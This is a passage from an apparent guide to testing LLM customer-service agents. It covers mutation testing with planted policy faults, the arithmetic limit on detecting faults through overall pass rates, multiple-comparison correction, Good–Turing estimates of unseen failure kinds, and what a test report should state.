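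| Suite | Tests (airline, shop) | Airline faults caught | Shop faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaT² | 300, 276 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Written directly from the conversations by a language model | 126, 83 | 6 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| AgentEval | 90, 83 | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

AgentEval's suites had fewer than a third as many tests as AdaT²'s, so size may explain much of the gap. AgentEval missed three airline faults, which were touched by 0, 3 and 1 of its tests, compared with 7, 13 and 13 of AdaT²'s. A random 90 of AdaT²'s 300 tests would include about 2, 4 and 4 of these, which suggests a small advantage beyond size. But this comparison covers only faults that AgentEval missed, which favours AdaT². Lin and colleagues consider the data too limited for significance tests because there is only one suite per method.

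All three suites missed the same four faults in the shop's agent. The faults changed the rules on identifying a customer by user ID, transferring to a human, accepting reasons for a cancellation, and exchanging an item only for another version of the same product. These rules seem to cover everyday parts of the shop's work, so even AdaT²'s 276 tests left important gaps.

### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

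In many of the real faults that Lin and colleagues found in the unaltered agents, by contrast, the written policy was correct but the agent failed to apply it. The telephone company's agent resumed a suspended line without checking for unpaid bills, although the customer owed $425. The bank's agent closed a credit-card account while a replacement card was in transit, even though its search had just returned the rule against doing so.

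When someone rewrites a rule in the policy, the agent will probably follow the wrong rule consistently. A single run will usually expose a fault that appears in 95% of runs, but if a fault appears in only 20% of runs, a single run will miss it four times out of five. Mutation scores based on rewritten rules may therefore overstate how well a suite finds intermittent failures. They are better evidence of how well the suite works for retesting after a prompt edit, when a developer might have worded a rule wrongly.

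A wider variety of mutants would help. Bhardwaj suggests deleting or reordering instructions, removing a tool or giving it a misleading description, swapping the model for a weaker one, and cutting off part of the context. But mutation testing is usually justified by the coupling effect, the assumption that tests which catch simple faults will also catch complicated ones. Bhardwaj considers this well established for ordinary code but notes that nobody has checked it at scale for agents.

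Some mutants also behave just like the original. Replacing "summarise" with "condense" in a prompt may change nothing, and no test can detect a change that has no effect. Bhardwaj excludes such mutants from the score, and presumes that a mutant is equivalent to the original if repeated runs show no significant difference. This could inflate a weak suite's score if the runs use the suite's own tests, because harmful mutants that the suite misses would be excluded instead of counting against it.

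### How an average can hide a broken tool

A suite can also miss faults because of how the tester defines detection. Yadav (2026), in *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, compares a generated suite with the archive of a quality-diversity search, which holds one test in each cell of a grid. A language model read an airline's policy and tool descriptions, extracted 30 requirements, and wrote three tests for each: an ordinary request, an unusual one, and a difficult but innocent one. Yadav then planted seven faults in the agent. A suite counted as detecting a fault if its overall pass rate fell by more than 10 percentage points and a 95% interval for the drop excluded zero.

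By this definition, the 90 generated tests detected one fault of the seven, and the benchmark's own 50 hand-written tasks detected none. Yadav shows that much of this result was predictable. A fault can turn a pass into a failure only on the tests that it affects, so if b of those tests passed beforehand, in a suite of N tests, then:

largest drop the affected tests can cause = b / N

Yadav could trace which tests were affected for five of the seven faults. For the generated suite, the drops were:

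| Planted fault | Tests affected, of 90 | Largest possible drop | Observed drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| deleted the 24-hour cancellation rule | 0 | 0 points | 4 points |
| changed a "cannot" to "can" | 3 | 2 points | 0 points |
| removed the cancellation tool | 12 | 9 points | 8 points |
| always transfers to a human | 9 | 10 points | 14 points |
| kept only the first 40% of the policy | 51 | 49 points | 2 points |

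For four of these faults, the largest possible drop was 10 points or less, but detection required a drop of more than 10, so the affected tests alone could never have triggered detection. The agent that always transferred customers was detected because it also failed tests that the tracing had not linked to the fault. A large possible drop didn't guarantee detection, since removing 60% of the policy lowered the pass rate by only 2 points.

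The hand-written tasks gave a more misleading result. Removing the cancellation tool broke all three previously passing tasks that needed it, but the overall pass rate rose from 25 to 27 out of 50 because chance improvements on other tasks outnumbered these failures.

Yadav proposes scoring the affected tests separately. On the 12 generated tests that involved cancellation, the pass rate fell by 67 points, but each test had run only once. When Yadav reran the seven hand-written cancellation tasks three times each, the original agent passed only 3 of 21 runs, so two of its three earlier passes had probably been lucky. Yadav could have afforded to repeat the whole study, since the 1,120 airline conversations cost $3.17. The study is a pilot with one example of each fault, and one model played the agent, the customer and the judge. The b/N limit is arithmetic, though, so it would apply to any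 test suite.

Over the four amounts in the first table, the developer's edit to the refund agent raised the pass rate from 51% to 88%, which conceals the new fault at $100. The tester should therefore compare the two versions at each boundary separately. If nothing has changed and she runs 50 independent tests at a 5% significance level, she has a 92% chance of at least one false alarm. Bhardwaj uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires the smallest of the 50 p-values to be at most 0.1%. A sharp change can meet this standard with few runs. For example, a fall from nine passes in ten to one in ten would happen by chance about 0.05% of the time.

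She should keep an overall score as well, because some faults have effects in unexpected places. The fault that sent every customer to a human also shows why it helps to record actions. A program that compared only the final state of the airline's database measured a drop of 7 points, too small to distinguish from chance, while a judge that read the conversations measured a drop of 22. When the correct action is to refuse, handing the customer over leaves the database in the same state, so the program can't detect the error.

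### Estimating the chance of a new kind of failure

A tester has to stop at some point, and it would help her to know how likely the next test is to reveal something new. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes Marcel Böhme's insight that ecologists face the same problem when they sample a forest and want to know how many species they have missed. Böhme introduced this approach in *STADS* (2018), short for Software Testing and Analysis as Discovery of Species.

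Suppose she draws 500 requests at random from the shop's recent traffic and runs each once on the new version. The agent fails 30, and after confirming the failures she sorts them into seven kinds:

| Kind of failure | Times seen |
|---|---|
| refuses a refund just under the limit | 14 |
| miscounts the days since purchase | 7 |
| pays for an item sold as non-refundable | 4 |
| refunds the wrong item in an order | 2 |
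| three other kinds | 1 each |

The Good–Turing estimate uses only the number of kinds seen exactly once, f₁, and the number of tests, n:

chance that the next test shows a new kind of failure ≈ f₁ / n = 3 / 500 = 0.6%

To see why this works, imagine she had run the 500 requests in a different order. Three of the requests each produced a kind of failure that no other request did, so if any of those three had come last, it would have revealed a new kind of failure. If every order is equally likely, the chance that one of the three comes last is 3 in 500.

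In a shop with 1,000 refund requests a day, about six would fail each day in ways she has never seen. A count of three is small, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.1% and 1.8%. The number of missing kinds is even less certain. It can be estimated with the Chao1 formula, which AgentAssay uses to estimate how many tool sequences an agent has. The formula is f₁² / (2f₂), where f₁ is the number of kinds seen once and f₂ is the number seen twice. Here it gives 9/2, or four to five more kinds. If one more kind had turned up twice, the estimate would have been about two.

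The estimate also depends on how she sorts the failures. If she treated every wording as a new kind, all 30 would be unique and the estimate would be 6%. She should decide on the categories before she looks at the results. She should also remove false alarms before counting, since a judge's odd mistakes can easily look like rare kinds of failure.

If the agent passes all 500 tests, f₁ is zero for failures, but the risk isn't necessarily zero. *Assurances in Software Testing* explains that the Good–Turing estimate can then serve as an upper bound on the chance of an error. To use it this way, she would sort the *successful* runs into kinds, for example by the sequence of tools the agent called. If four sequences appeared only once each, the chance of a new one would be about 0.8%, and the chance of a failure would be lower, provided that every failure involves a new sequence. That assumption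 is doubtful because an agent can pay the wrong customer with the same tools it uses to pay the right one. The limit of about 3/n for a clean random sample doesn't depend on this assumption.

### Why adaptive search cannot supply the estimate

The calculation assumes that each test is an independent draw from the same source. A guided search breaks this assumption because earlier results determine later tests. Suppose it finds one of the rare failures and generates 20 variations that fail in the same way. That kind of failure has now been seen more than once, so f₁ falls from three to two, although the variations reveal nothing about the rest of the input space. If the same happens with the other two, the estimate falls to zero. A search that rewards novelty can instead make the estimate too high by collecting many unusual failures once each. In both cases, the estimate would not apply to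 the shop's customers.

The tester should therefore use two separate sets of tests. For the first, she can search for failures with whatever method works best, and stop when, say, 300 further runs have produced no new confirmed kind of failure. For the second, which estimates the remaining risk, she needs a random sample of realistic requests that she hasn't used to search for failures or adjust the prompt. If the agent isn't in use yet, requests that customers sent to human staff are a reasonable substitute, although people may write differently to a machine.

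The shop should decide what failure rate it can accept before it sees the test results. For a very serious failure, random testing may never be enough. To show with 95% confidence that the agent closes the wrong account less than once in 10,000 requests, the shop would need about 30,000 random tests without one such failure. It would be more sensible to put a check in the tool's code.

Another person can judge whether the testing was adequate only if the report gives the details behind its conclusions. For the refund agent, it might state:

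| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Version tested | model, prompt, tools and policy as of 1 October |
| Definition of a boundary | a change of at least 50 points in the approval rate over $1 |
| Results on both sides of each known boundary | approved 11 of 20 requests for $100 and 1 of 20 for $101 |
| Source of the tests | 60 written by hand, 900 from a guided search, 500 drawn at random from last month's requests |
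| Reliability of the judge | a person confirmed 41 of the 60 failures it reported in the search and found 2 missed failures in 100 passes |
| Planted faults | the developer chose ten in advance, and the suite caught seven |
| Failure rate in the random sample | 30 of 500, or 6% (95% interval 4.2% to 8.4%) |
| Kinds of failure in the random sample | seven, three of them seen once |
| Stopping rule | end the search after 300 runs with no new confirmed kind |
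| Not tested | languages other than English, and conversations longer than ten turns |
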